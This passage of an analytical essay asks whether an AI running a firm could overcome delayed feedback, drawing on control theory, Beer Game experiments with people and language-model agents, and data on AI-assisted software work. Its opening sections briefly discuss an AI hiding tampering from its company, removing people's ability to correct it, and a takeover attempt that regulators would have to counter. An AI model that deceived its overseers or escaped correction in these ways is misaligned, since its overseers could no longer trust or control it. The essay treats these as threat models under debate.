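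Edelman objected that an AI would have to hide its tampering almost perfectly, and that businesses already take expensive steps to prevent employee fraud. Christiano answered that the hiding wouldn't need to be perfect. In many fields, a company could quickly train away any problem common enough to affect its profits, and it would have little reason to ask what the AI had really learned. How convincing this is depends on who suffers when the training goes wrong. Edelman thinks the company would bear much of the harm and would therefore be careful.

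### Firms run entirely by AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives a more ambitious account in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*. He thinks people overlook advantages that AIs would have simply because they are software. A company could copy its best engineer or manager, with all their knowledge, as many times as it could afford. Copies of the AI in charge could work throughout the company and share what they learned.

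Patel also imagines an AI CEO using enormous computing power to simulate how a market would develop over the next ten years. Barak and Edelman's argument applies directly to the simulation, since it can't recover information that chaos has destroyed, but much less to the copying. An AI whose copies handled sales and visited suppliers could learn about a problem without waiting for news of it to pass through several layers of managers, each with a reason to play it down, though the copies still couldn't make a customer decide sooner.

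Patel accepts that a company needs some outside check. Its internal planning may be more efficient than a market in the short run, but its measures of success can drift from what customers want, and competition corrects this only slowly.

### Strategies that change as they go

Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against an elaborate strategy that an AI fixes in advance, but an AI CEO doesn't have to plan that way. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives the example of pinball, where an expert tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. A company can similarly keep cash in reserve, use several suppliers, and avoid commitments that depend on one forecast.

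Suppose a project has ten stages, each lasting three months, and each stage has an independent 80% chance of going as predicted. A fixed plan that needs every prediction to be right succeeds about 11% of the time. A company that sees the result of each stage and tries again after a failure will eventually finish, taking just over three years on average, compared with two and a half if nothing fails. It also needs much less foresight, because it never has to predict more than the current stage.

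Barak and Edelman's essay doesn't rule out an AI CEO that works like this. The AI advisor they describe already does, in a sense, because it recommends decisions whose results people can measure. Many steps towards power would also improve ordinary measures, such as revenue, number of customers or computing capacity. An AI could therefore pursue a long-term goal through steps that each look sensible to a human board.

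This removes much of the difference between the two firms, but it doesn't show which one would win. Edelman asked a commenter why an AI without superhuman long-term planning should be more likely to take over the world than ambitious people with short-term AI tools. Those people can revise their strategies too, so the AI would need some other advantage, such as the copying Patel describes or the hidden tampering in Christiano's story.

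Revising a strategy doesn't remove the delay before results arrive either. In the earlier example, where the forecasting error doubles every month, a company with an up-to-date view each month never relies on a forecast whose error has more than doubled. If its reports are ten months old, the error has already grown a thousandfold by the time they arrive. The ten-stage example also assumes that the company knows the result of each stage as soon as it ends and can try again after any failure.

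Delay can also offset an advantage in intelligence. Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that controllers with faster feedback can compensate for a clever agent's moves with much less intelligence, unless those moves disable them. If an AI company had to wait a year to see how a takeover attempt was going, while regulators could see the effects within a week, the regulators might be able to respond many times before the AI could adjust.

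### Where the views part

Both sides can accept that nobody can predict the distant future in detail and that a sensible agent revises its plans. Their remaining disagreement depends on four points:

1. How much delay costs. If plans lose most of their value in the months before results arrive, Barak and Edelman's doubts still apply to a strategy that an AI keeps revising. Kosoy's approach works better if the processes that matter change slowly enough for old information to remain useful.
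2. How well agents perform under delay. An AI might allow for late results better than a human manager does, or it might do worse because it learned from tasks with quick feedback.
3. Whether AI can shorten the delay. Patel's copies could bring news from inside a company sooner, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests that the wait for customers, regulators and other organizations would remain.
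4. What happens when a move can't be undone. A company can't try again after a failure that bankrupts it or exposes its plans. People face the same problem in Christiano's story if an AI takes away their ability to correct it before they discover what it has done.

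## What slow feedback costs even a perfect planner

The driver who saw the road ten seconds late kept correcting an error he had already removed. He could have avoided this by keeping track of his steering, but he still couldn't have responded to a gust until he saw its effect ten seconds later. Even a perfect planner with delayed feedback therefore has to accept some error, and how much depends mainly on the process it is trying to control.

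### Correcting the same error twice

Suppose an agent wants to keep some quantity at a target. Each month it removes a fraction k of the error it sees, but its reports are d months old. If x(n) is the error in month n, then

x(n+1) = x(n) − k·x(n−d)

Suppose the reports are one month old and the agent always removes the whole error it sees, so k is 1. A disturbance creates an error of 1. The agent doesn't see it for a month, then removes it. The next report still shows an error of 1, so the agent removes it again and ends up at −1. The errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeat. If k is 0.5, they run 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and shrink toward 0. If k is 1.5, they run 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.6 and keep growing.

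Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, gives the exact limit and credits it to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. The errors die away only if k is above 0 and

k < 2·cos(πd / (2d+1))

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one month, 0.62 with two months, 0.24 with six and about 0.13 with twelve. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit.

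An agent just below the limit still swings back and forth for a long time. With a twelve-month delay, an agent that never overshoots can correct only about 3% of the visible error each month. At that rate, half the error remains 30 months after the disturbance.

### Counting the corrections under way

The standard device for keeping a tally of corrections that haven't shown up in the reports yet is the Smith predictor, which Otto Smith introduced in 1957. The controller runs a model of the process twice, once with the delay and once without, and acts on

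corrected reading = latest report − delayed model + undelayed model

Suppose an agency wants to keep 100 tonnes of fish in a lake where, for simplicity, no fish breed or die. Its surveys take a year to process, so the latest one, which shows 90 tonnes, describes the lake a year ago. In the agency's model, the stock was also 90 tonnes a year ago, and releases since then have brought it to 100. The agency corrects the survey by subtracting the model's figure for a year ago and adding its figure for today. This gives 90 − 90 + 100 = 100 tonnes, so the agency releases nothing.

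If the survey shows 87 tonnes instead, the corrected reading is 97, and the agency releases 3 tonnes. The next survey may also show 87, but the undelayed model now includes the extra fish, so the corrected reading is 87 − 90 + 103 = 100, and the agency doesn't release another 3 tonnes.

Wafi (2026) derives in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* that when the model is exact, the delay no longer affects whether the feedback loop is stable, so an engineer can design the controller as if there were no delay. The process still responds late, and a disturbance still has its full effect until the controller detects it.

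When the model is wrong, some of the instability can come back. If the agency expects results after twelve months but they take fourteen, it will see two months of missing fish and release more. Wafi gives a condition that guarantees stability for a process that is stable on its own. In the simplest case, where the agent would close about 63% of any gap within T months if there were no delay, it can misjudge the delay by anything less than T months and remain stable. Correcting more aggressively makes T smaller, so the agent has to know the delay more accurately.

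The delay may also change from one action to the next. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* notes that the Smith predictor assumes a constant delay and may do worse when the delay varies a lot. An organization would often have this problem, since one regulator may answer in a month and another in a year.

The Smith predictor also fails when deviations grow by themselves. It carries an old surprise forward unchanged, so 3 tonnes missing a year ago count as 3 tonnes missing now. If the shortfall grew by 10% a month, it would now be about 9.4 tonnes. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg, 2022) explains that the predictor can't stabilize most systems of this kind, although it can handle one that accumulates whatever enters it, like the lake. A controller that estimates the system's past state and uses the model to project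 it forward can stabilize growing deviations too.

Cao and colleagues apply this to the human body, where visual feedback takes about 110 to 160 milliseconds to affect movement. A Smith predictor might explain how the brain guides a reaching hand, but not how it keeps the body upright, because a small lean grows into a fall.

Better controllers also have limits in unstable systems, where deviations grow unless corrected. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, show that a controller following a fixed linear rule can tolerate delays only up to a maximum if it must also work at every shorter delay. An agent that knows the delay exactly can design a controller for it, but an agent that must allow for a wide range of delays may have no single controller that works for all of them.

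Wafi simulated a neural network controller that had learned to operate a valve in a process without delay. The process took about 156 seconds to complete 63% of its response to a change. Without a predictor, the network coped with delays of up to about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. With a Smith predictor, it also followed its target in tests on a version of the process in which deviations grew on their own. This seems to conflict with the result Cao and colleagues describe, but Wafi cautions that the runs were of limited length and don't prove stability. They may have ended before a slow failure became visible.

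### The error that remains

Now suppose the agent has an exact model and counts all its corrections. Each month the existing error grows by a factor a, the agent adds a correction u, and an unpredictable disturbance w adds to the result:

x(n+1) = a·x(n) + u(n) + w(n)

The disturbances average zero and are independent of each other. Their variance, which is the average of their squared size, is s². When the agent chooses its correction in month n, it knows only what the error was in month n−d. It therefore hasn't seen the effects of the last d disturbances, or of the one about to happen. A disturbance that has had i months to grow is a^i times its original size, so it contributes s²·a^(2i) to the variance. The lowest variance that any controller can achieve is

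s² · (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d))

With no delay, the variance is s². With a twelve-month delay, it is 13 times as large if a is 1, and about 52 times as large if a is 1.1. The typical error, the square root of the variance, is then 3.6 or 7.2 times as large as without delay.

A more intelligent agent can't get below this minimum with the same reports. Its corrections can depend only on what the reports contain, and the unseen disturbances are unrelated to that, so any correction is as likely to add to those disturbances as to cancel them.

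Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, prove a more general limit for an agent whose corrections take effect one step later. It holds for any controller that can't use information from the future, including a neural network. The typical error, measured as above, is at least

2^h / √(2πe)

where h is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next disturbance once all the earlier ones are known. For independent disturbances that follow a normal distribution, this comes to s, which agrees with the formula above when d is 0. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives related limits that also depend on how fast deviations grow.

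Intelligence does help if the disturbances follow a pattern that a less capable agent has missed. But with a delay, the agent has to predict further ahead. Suppose each month's disturbance equals 80% of the previous month's plus a new random amount. Last month's disturbance then explains 64% of the variation in this month's. With a twelve-month delay, the latest disturbance the agent can work out from its reports is from 13 months ago, and it explains only 0.3%.

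### How much good planning saves

An agent that doesn't count its corrections can still do fairly well if it corrects gently. With a twelve-month delay and a equal to 1, its error variance is about 57s² when it corrects 1% each month, 19s² at 6%, 31s² at 10% and 119s² at 12%. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) finds the same pattern in a continuous version of the problem, where the variance has a single minimum as the corrections get stronger.

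The perfect planner gets 13 and the best simple rule gets 19, but without the delay either would get 1. Perfect planning reduces the typical error by about 18% relative to the best simple rule, while removing the delay would reduce the perfect planner's typical error by 72%. A badly chosen rule can do far worse, so good planning helps more against opponents who overreact than against cautious ones.

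Engineers use the minimum variance to judge whether a better controller would be worth having. Blachuta and Bialic (2005) describe the usual measure, which divides the minimum by the variance under the current controller. In one of their simulations of a delayed process, a conventionally tuned controller had a typical error of 0.34, and the best possible controller had 0.20. Even a perfect controller could therefore remove only about 40% of the error.

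### Slow delays in slow worlds

The harm done by a delay depends on how quickly deviations grow. The following figures are for a perfect planner with a twelve-month delay:

| Time for a deviation to double | Minimum variance, compared with no delay | Typical error, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| It never grows | 13 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 years | 15 | 3.9 |
| 1 year | 28 | 5.3 |
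| 6 months | 74 | 8.6 |
| 3 months | 690 | 26 |

If deviations take 20 years to double, they barely grow during a year's delay. The agent still has to tolerate 13 months of accumulated disturbances, which it can do if they are small. If deviations double every three months, a disturbance grows to 16 times its size in a year, and the agent may be unable to keep the error within any useful range.

Some deviations shrink on their own, as when customers return after a brief scare. If they shrink by 10% a month, an agent that does nothing will have an error variance of about 5.3s². With a twelve-month delay, the best possible controller lowers this only to 4.9s², because most of each disturbance has faded by the time the agent sees it. Planning therefore improves little on doing nothing, although the delay also does little harm in this case.

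The agent can improve its position by changing something other than its calculations. It could shorten the delay, or find an indicator that gives partial news of a disturbance early. It could also make the disturbances smaller, for example by buying from several suppliers, or slow their growth by letting staff correct problems on the spot. These are the minimum variances with a twelve-month delay, again as multiples of s²:

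| Change | Deviations don't grow | Deviations grow 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 52 |
| Delay falls to six months | 7 | 13 |
| An indicator immediately explains half the variance of each past disturbance | 7 | 26 |
| Disturbances are half as large | 3.3 | 13 |
| Deviations stop growing | – | 13 |

The early indicator is as useful as halving the delay when deviations don't grow. If they do grow, halving the delay is much better, because the oldest unseen disturbances have grown the most and a shorter delay removes them completely.

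### Lags in practice

Havranek and Rusnak (2013) collected 67 published studies of how prices respond after a central bank raises interest rates. On average, prices took 29 months to reach their lowest point. The lag was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 months in post-transition economies, which had earlier moved from central planning to markets. After a rise of one percentage point, the maximum fall in prices averaged 0.9%. Countries with more developed financial systems tended to have longer lags.

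If a central bank saw no effect for 29 months and didn't account for its earlier decisions, it could correct only about 5% of the visible error each month before its corrections became unstable. This overstates the problem because Havránek and Rusnák (2012), in the working-paper version, define the lag as the time until the effect on prices is greatest, so a central bank may learn something useful much sooner.

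Treating a gradual response as a complete delay can make the minimum error look much too large. Blachuta and Bialic simulated a process that responded gradually but had no true delay, then approximated it with a model that had one. The minimum typical error was 0.20 in the approximate model but only 0.075 in the original process. However, reaching 0.075 required corrections more than ten times as large, which a real organization might be unable to make.

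Delays in acting and observing also add up. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build a factory and another six to find out how well its products sell. The total delay is 24 months, so even instant sales reports would remove only a quarter of it.

### What the calculations leave out

The minimum applies to an agent that already knows how the process works. A real agent also has to learn this from its results, and delay slows the learning. If it tries one thing at a time and waits a year for each result, it gets five results in five years. If it starts a new trial every month without waiting, it gets 49, but it has to choose the first twelve before seeing any results and may have trouble telling which trial caused which effect.

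An organization can also do many things at once. A chain with 100 shops can try different prices in different places and learn from all of them after the same delay. If disturbances are independent across shops, the typical error in the chain's average is a tenth of that in a single shop. But a recession would affect every shop, so opening more of them wouldn't reduce the error it causes.

Many goals also tolerate large errors. Suppose a company is safe as long as its error stays below ten times the typical monthly disturbance, and the disturbances are normally distributed. With a twelve-month delay and deviations that don't grow, a perfect planner exceeds that limit about 0.6% of the time. If deviations grow by 10% a month, this rises to about 17%. A company that only wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate even larger errors, because errors in its favour help it, even though they raise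 the variance as much as harmful ones do.

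## How people and AI agents perform when feedback is delayed

Even a perfect planner makes some errors when feedback is late, but people often do far worse than this minimum. The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Game, a classroom supply-chain exercise that dates from the 1960s. Researchers have recently replaced the human players with language models, which gives some idea of how much a better agent would reduce the harm from delay.

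### The Beer Game

Four players each run one firm: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the firm below and decides how much to order from the firm above, while the factory brews its own. Orders and shipments both take time, so new beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a firm pays 50 cents for every case in stock and $1 for every case it owes its customer. The players try to minimize their combined costs, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

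The public buys four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This single change usually leads teams to place orders that swing more widely at each stage up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games played by students and executives. Customers' weekly purchases rose by four cases, but the factory's weekly orders rose by an average of 28, from 4 to a peak of 32. The firms first ran out of beer, with backlogs that peaked at an average of 35 cases. A few weeks later they had too much, with stocks that peaked at an average of 40.

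Sterman simulated firms that followed a simple ordering rule and knew only what the players knew. The human teams' costs were ten times those of the simulated firms, so the teams could have avoided about nine-tenths of their costs.

This figure probably overstates the role of poor judgment in real markets. Sterman chose the rule's settings by testing many of them on this same game, so the rule had some benefit of hindsight. The game also has only one disturbance, which keeps the unavoidable cost of delay low. If demand jumped unpredictably every few weeks, even a perfect player would pay much more. On the other hand, Sterman discarded 37 of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, and the teams that kept careless records may also have played worse.

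### Forgetting what is on the way

Sterman then asked what the players were doing wrong. He fitted each player's decisions to the rule

order = expected sales + α·(target − stock − β·beer on order)

with no order allowed to fall below zero. Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of both is 1. The average player had a β of 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the beer on order.

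For example, a wholesaler sells 4 cases of beer a week and wants 12 in stock. Because deliveries take four weeks, it normally has 16 cases on order. Its stock has fallen to 4, but it has already ordered the missing 8 cases, so 24 are on the way. If β is 1, the target is 12 + 16 = 28, and the wholesaler orders 4 + (28 − 4 − 24) = 4 cases, which replaces what it sells. If β is 0.34, the target is 12 + 0.34 × 16, or about 17.4, and it orders 4 + (17.4 − 4 − 0.34 × 24), or about 9 cases. It will order too much again next week for the same reason, and all the extra beer will arrive after the shortage is over.

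Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet. The driver made the same mistake when he kept steering left because his view of the road was ten seconds old.

The players' errors were mostly systematic. Sterman replaced each player with the rule that best matched that player's decisions, which removed the random week-to-week variation but kept the systematic errors. Costs fell by only about 5%. Most players also blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once. Sterman suggests that this misplaced blame made it harder for them to learn from the game.

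Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders. The bullwhip effect remained, so uncertainty about customers doesn't explain the problem either.

### Language models as the four firms

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had a language-model agent run each of the four firms. Each week, the agent received a description of its own firm's stock, backlog and latest orders, and replied with the number of cases to order. Customers ordered four cases a week and then eight, the usual pattern. They ran each version 30 times and compared the results with games played by more than 100 students in 12 groups at Georgia Tech.

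These results are from 25-week games in which the agents got no special help. The last column gives the standard deviation of the cost as a share of its mean. For scale, four firms that each kept 12 cases in stock throughout would pay $600.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
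| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Only seven student teams played for 25 weeks, and Long and colleagues left out one whose costs reached almost $80,000. They give the average for the other six as $6,739, although the costs they list average $6,239. Two very expensive games raise the average well above the median, which is about $3,500. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick therefore did about as well as a typical student team, and their averages are lower mainly because they avoided very expensive games. Qwen-3 4B, on average, matched the best student team.

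Long and colleagues report the largest difference in 20-week games, where the best arrangement of agents incurred average costs of $652, 80% less than the students' average of $3,207. That was also 62% less than the median student team's $1,735 and slightly less than the best team's $695.50. These agents had the help of a spending limit and information about what customers were buying. Long and colleagues credit the result to Qwen-3 4B, but their appendix lists it under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

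Older models did much worse. In the 20-week game, GPT-4o mini's costs averaged $7,093, more than twice the students', while those of GPT-5 mini, a newer model from the same company, averaged $2,142. Language models evidently differ in how well they allow for delay.

### Why identical games turn out differently

An agent whose runs cost $3,927 on average and sometimes more than $8,000 is a poor choice for a company that gets only one attempt. All 30 runs had the same customers, rules and instructions, so the differences in cost came from the agents. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent in the same position may order five cases in one run and six in another.

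Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". It concerns how much the order for a particular week differs between repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders swing from week to week within one game. The retailer's orders differed little between games and the factory's differed a lot, and at each firm the differences tended to grow as the game went on. They appeared even when customers bought four cases every week.

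A simplified mathematical model in the same work helps explain the growth. Each firm counts all the beer it has on order, so it avoids the mistake Sterman found. It forecasts sales by moving its previous forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order it received. It then orders enough to cover the forecast for θ weeks, where θ is the delivery time plus one. When the forecast rises by one case a week, the firm wants θ more cases in stock or on order, and it orders them all at once. Its supplier sees this jump, raises its own forecast, and does the same.

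If the random part of each decision has variance σ², the variance of orders at the k-th firm in the chain is at least

2σ²·(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With a delivery time of three weeks and a λ of 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. The variance of the orders that reach the factory, the fourth firm, is at least 103 times σ².

A common way to make a language model more reliable is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order, with votes over 10 answers and then over 100, but the costly extremes remained and the orders still varied widely between runs. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

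Their main explanation is that the models had no sound method for managing stock. The agents overreacted to backlogs or ignored beer on order, and asking again produced the same bad reasoning. This explains why the orders stayed bad, but not why they varied between runs, since a consistent mistake should give similar orders each time. The growth of small differences explains the variation better. Even if voting cut the variance of each decision a hundredfold, the factory's orders in the example would still vary about as much as a single decision does without voting.

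In the model, delay can also harm firms that remember every order they have placed. They still amplify swings in orders if they treat each order from the firm they supply as new information about demand. They could avoid this if they knew that customers' habits hadn't changed, but only the retailer sees customers.

### What helped the agents

Long and colleagues told every agent how much customers were buying that week. In 20-week games, this lowered costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 7% for Qwen-3 4B and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied brought GPT-4o mini's total cost reduction to 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Information about stocks and beer on order gave little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse, so a lack of data doesn't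 fully explain the agents' trouble with beer on order.

A spending limit worked by preventing the worst decisions, since an agent that ran out of beer could no longer respond with an enormous order. The limit lowered costs in 20-week games by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B it made little difference over 20 weeks, but over 25 weeks it lowered the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. The variation between runs fell from 26% to 12%.

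Anyone setting such a limit needs to know roughly how much the firm ought to spend. Long and colleagues set theirs at twice the total customer demand, which they knew because they designed the game. They acknowledge that the right limit is hard to find when demand is uncertain. A limit that is too tight would stop an agent from responding to a real rise in sales.

Further training had the largest effect. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games in which customers' purchases varied randomly around different averages. After each batch, the training made decisions more likely if they had led to lower costs than the same firm's decisions in other games, and less likely if they had led to higher costs. The most successful version scored each decision by all of the firm's costs from that week until the end of the game, which allowed for the delay before an order had any effect.

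| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| After training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

After training, even the worst of the 30 runs was cheaper than the best 25-week student game, which cost $1,582.50. This is the clearest evidence that a better agent can avoid much of the harm that delay does to people's performance. The agents had no spending limit and no information from other firms, so they must have improved by using what they already had.

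In the successful training, all four firms used copies of one model, which learned from every firm's experience. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They say the separate models failed because none of them learned from the costs of the whole chain. But the most successful shared training also judged each decision by the firm's own costs, so the main advantage may have been the shared experience. An AI that ran every department of a company could train this way more easily than several companies that don't share their records.

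### One retailer and nine methods

*EnterpriseBench*, a set of business tests for AI agents by Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), includes an easier version of the game. The agent runs only the retailer, while the other firms follow fixed formulas that it doesn't know. Customers buy 100 units in the first week and 400 a week from the second week on. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and a shipment takes two weeks to arrive.

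Yang and colleagues compared up to nine ways of organizing an agent around the same language model. In Discussion, for example, several copies of the model exchange their reasoning until they agree. GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions after reviewing earlier attempts, and AMEM stores past reasoning for later use. Dynamic Cheatsheet retrieves helpful reasoning patterns from a collection, and in Self-Refine the model criticizes and revises its own answer.

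| Model | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19,400 (Discussion) | 56,100 (Dynamic Cheatsheet) |
| GPT-4.1 | 30,900 (GEPA) | 54,700 (Discussion) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29,900 (AMEM) | 46,700 (five methods) |
| GLM-5.2 | 19,900 (GEPA) | 46,700 (Self-Refine) |

No method was best with every model. Discussion gave the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because costs varied so much between identical agents in the experiments by Long and colleagues. A newer model didn't always lower the cost. When the agents only reasoned step by step, the cost was 25,400 with DeepSeek-V3 and 46,700 with its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cost of 46,700 appears seven times across three of the models, which suggests that many of the agents placed the same orders.

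These costs show how the agents compare with each other, but the comparison includes no human or ideal player, so it can't show how much of the cost was avoidable. It does show that more deliberation doesn't reliably make an agent better at handling delay.

Another of the tests looks more like running a company, but it gives the agent no feedback to act on. The agent reads about a consulting business and chooses how many consultants to keep, how much risk to take, and which projects to accept and when. The software then simulates the whole period, which lasts 96 steps in one published scenario, and reports the earnings. Because the agent can't act again until the simulation ends, the test measures open-loop planning and doesn't measure how well an agent would revise a strategy as results came in.

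The two tests also seem to measure different abilities. With DeepSeek-V3, the Reflexion method, in which the agent keeps notes on its past failures, had the second-highest earnings in the company simulation and the second-highest cost in the Beer Game. Someone who chooses an AI to run a company because of its business plans might get one that handles delayed results badly.

### Longer delays and harder problems

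Neither set of AI results compares short delays with long ones, but the mathematical model from Long and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect. If the delivery time in the earlier example doubles from three weeks to six, Γ rises from about 3.3 to 6.0. The random part of the agents' decisions then produces a variance at the factory of at least 512 times σ², compared with 103 before. Agents with longer delays would therefore need to be much more consistent to get equally steady results. However, the model leaves out some important features of the game. For instance, it allows negative orders, which would make large swings easier to correct than they really are.

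A company's head also faces problems that the Beer Game leaves out. The game's players know exactly what they are trying to minimize, the rules never change, and the reports they get are late but always accurate. A 25-week game lasts only about six times as long as an order takes to arrive, so it can't show whether an agent would stay steady for decades. Stronger models than these were available by late 2026 and might make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to learn how an organization works before they could allow for its delays.

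That could make it much harder to repeat the success of the trained Qwen agents. Like the agents in Crafter and BabyAI, they practised in a simulator that researchers could restart, and it had the same costs and four firms as the game that tested them. To practise running a real company this way, an AI would need an accurate simulator of the company, its customers and its competitors. If customers responded sooner in the simulator than in reality, the AI might repeat its decisions, like the fisheries agency that expected results two months too early.

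## Whether AI can shorten an organization's feedback loop

Once an agent plans well, it usually gains more from getting results sooner than from planning even better. How much sooner an AI could get them depends on which stages of the organization's feedback loop take the most time. In that loop, the organization observes the situation, decides what to do, carries out the decision, and waits for the world to respond. AI can speed up the first two stages, and also the third if the work happens on a computer. It has much less influence over the wait, which depends on things like customers, courts and factories.

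Here are two invented examples, one of a company that changes its prices and waits for customers to renew their contracts, and one of a programmer who fixes a bug in a website.

| | Changing prices | Fixing a website |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Deciding | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| Carrying out | 5 weeks | 2 days |
| Waiting for a response | 20 weeks | 0.5 days |
| Whole loop | 30 weeks | 5.5 days |
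| With instant observing and deciding | 25 weeks | 2.5 days |
| With instant carrying out as well | 20 weeks | 0.5 days |

Instant observation and decision shorten the website's loop by 55%, but the pricing loop by only 17%. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. In the pricing example, the three stages before the wait make up a third of the loop. Making them ten times faster speeds up the whole loop by a factor of 1.43, and making them infinitely fast only raises this to 1.5.

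A small reduction in delay can still be valuable. Suppose an unpredictable disturbance arrives every week, and a planner corrects for it as well as the available information allows. Cutting the delay from 30 weeks to 25 lowers the planner's typical error by 8% if deviations don't grow on their own, and by 23% if they grow by 5% a week.

### Faster coding and slower checking

Software companies have used AI heavily to carry out work, so they provide the best evidence of what happens to the other stages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it is added to the main program.

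By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the target. Other things changed at the company in those months, and He and colleagues estimate that AI itself raised the number to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

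The company mostly coped by having people check less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

Doubling output did not halve the time a change took. Before the increase, nine-tenths of the pull requests that received written human comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first recorded work on them. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The time for all pull requests also rose in 2025, then fell as more of them skipped human review.

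Simple queueing theory explains why a check can slow down so much. Suppose reviewers can handle an average of ten changes a day, and both the arrivals and the review times vary randomly. If an average of eight changes arrive each day, a change spends half a day in review on average, including its time in the queue. If 9.5 arrive, it spends two days. A 19% increase in submissions therefore makes the average review take four times as long, including the wait.

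A company can shorten this part of its loop by dropping the check, but then it learns less from each cycle. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no reviews or comments from anyone else. They were also merged faster than other pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but the researchers could not see faults that reached customers or code that had become harder to maintain.

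In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to follow the gain from writing code to releasing it. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, made 180% more changes to code and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

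Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to how poorly code and human effort substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. Suppose AI code and human effort contribute equally at one stage of production. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises that stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal shares are illustrative, but any elasticity below one limits how much extra code can raise output when human effort is fixed.

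Users can't respond to software until it is released. If a developer releases software 30% more often, the gap between releases shrinks by 23%, a gain far smaller than the increase in coding suggests. Releasing more often also doesn't guarantee that users will respond sooner. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to discover them. The data don't show which.

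### When the world that responds is a computer

AI research is more promising for short loops, because a researcher testing an idea often only has to wait for a computer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic measures how much of this work its Claude models do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by this measure, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

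An AI that leads a task can run a test, read the result and choose the next test without waiting for a person. The measure therefore suggests that some loops have become shorter, but it doesn't show by how much. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

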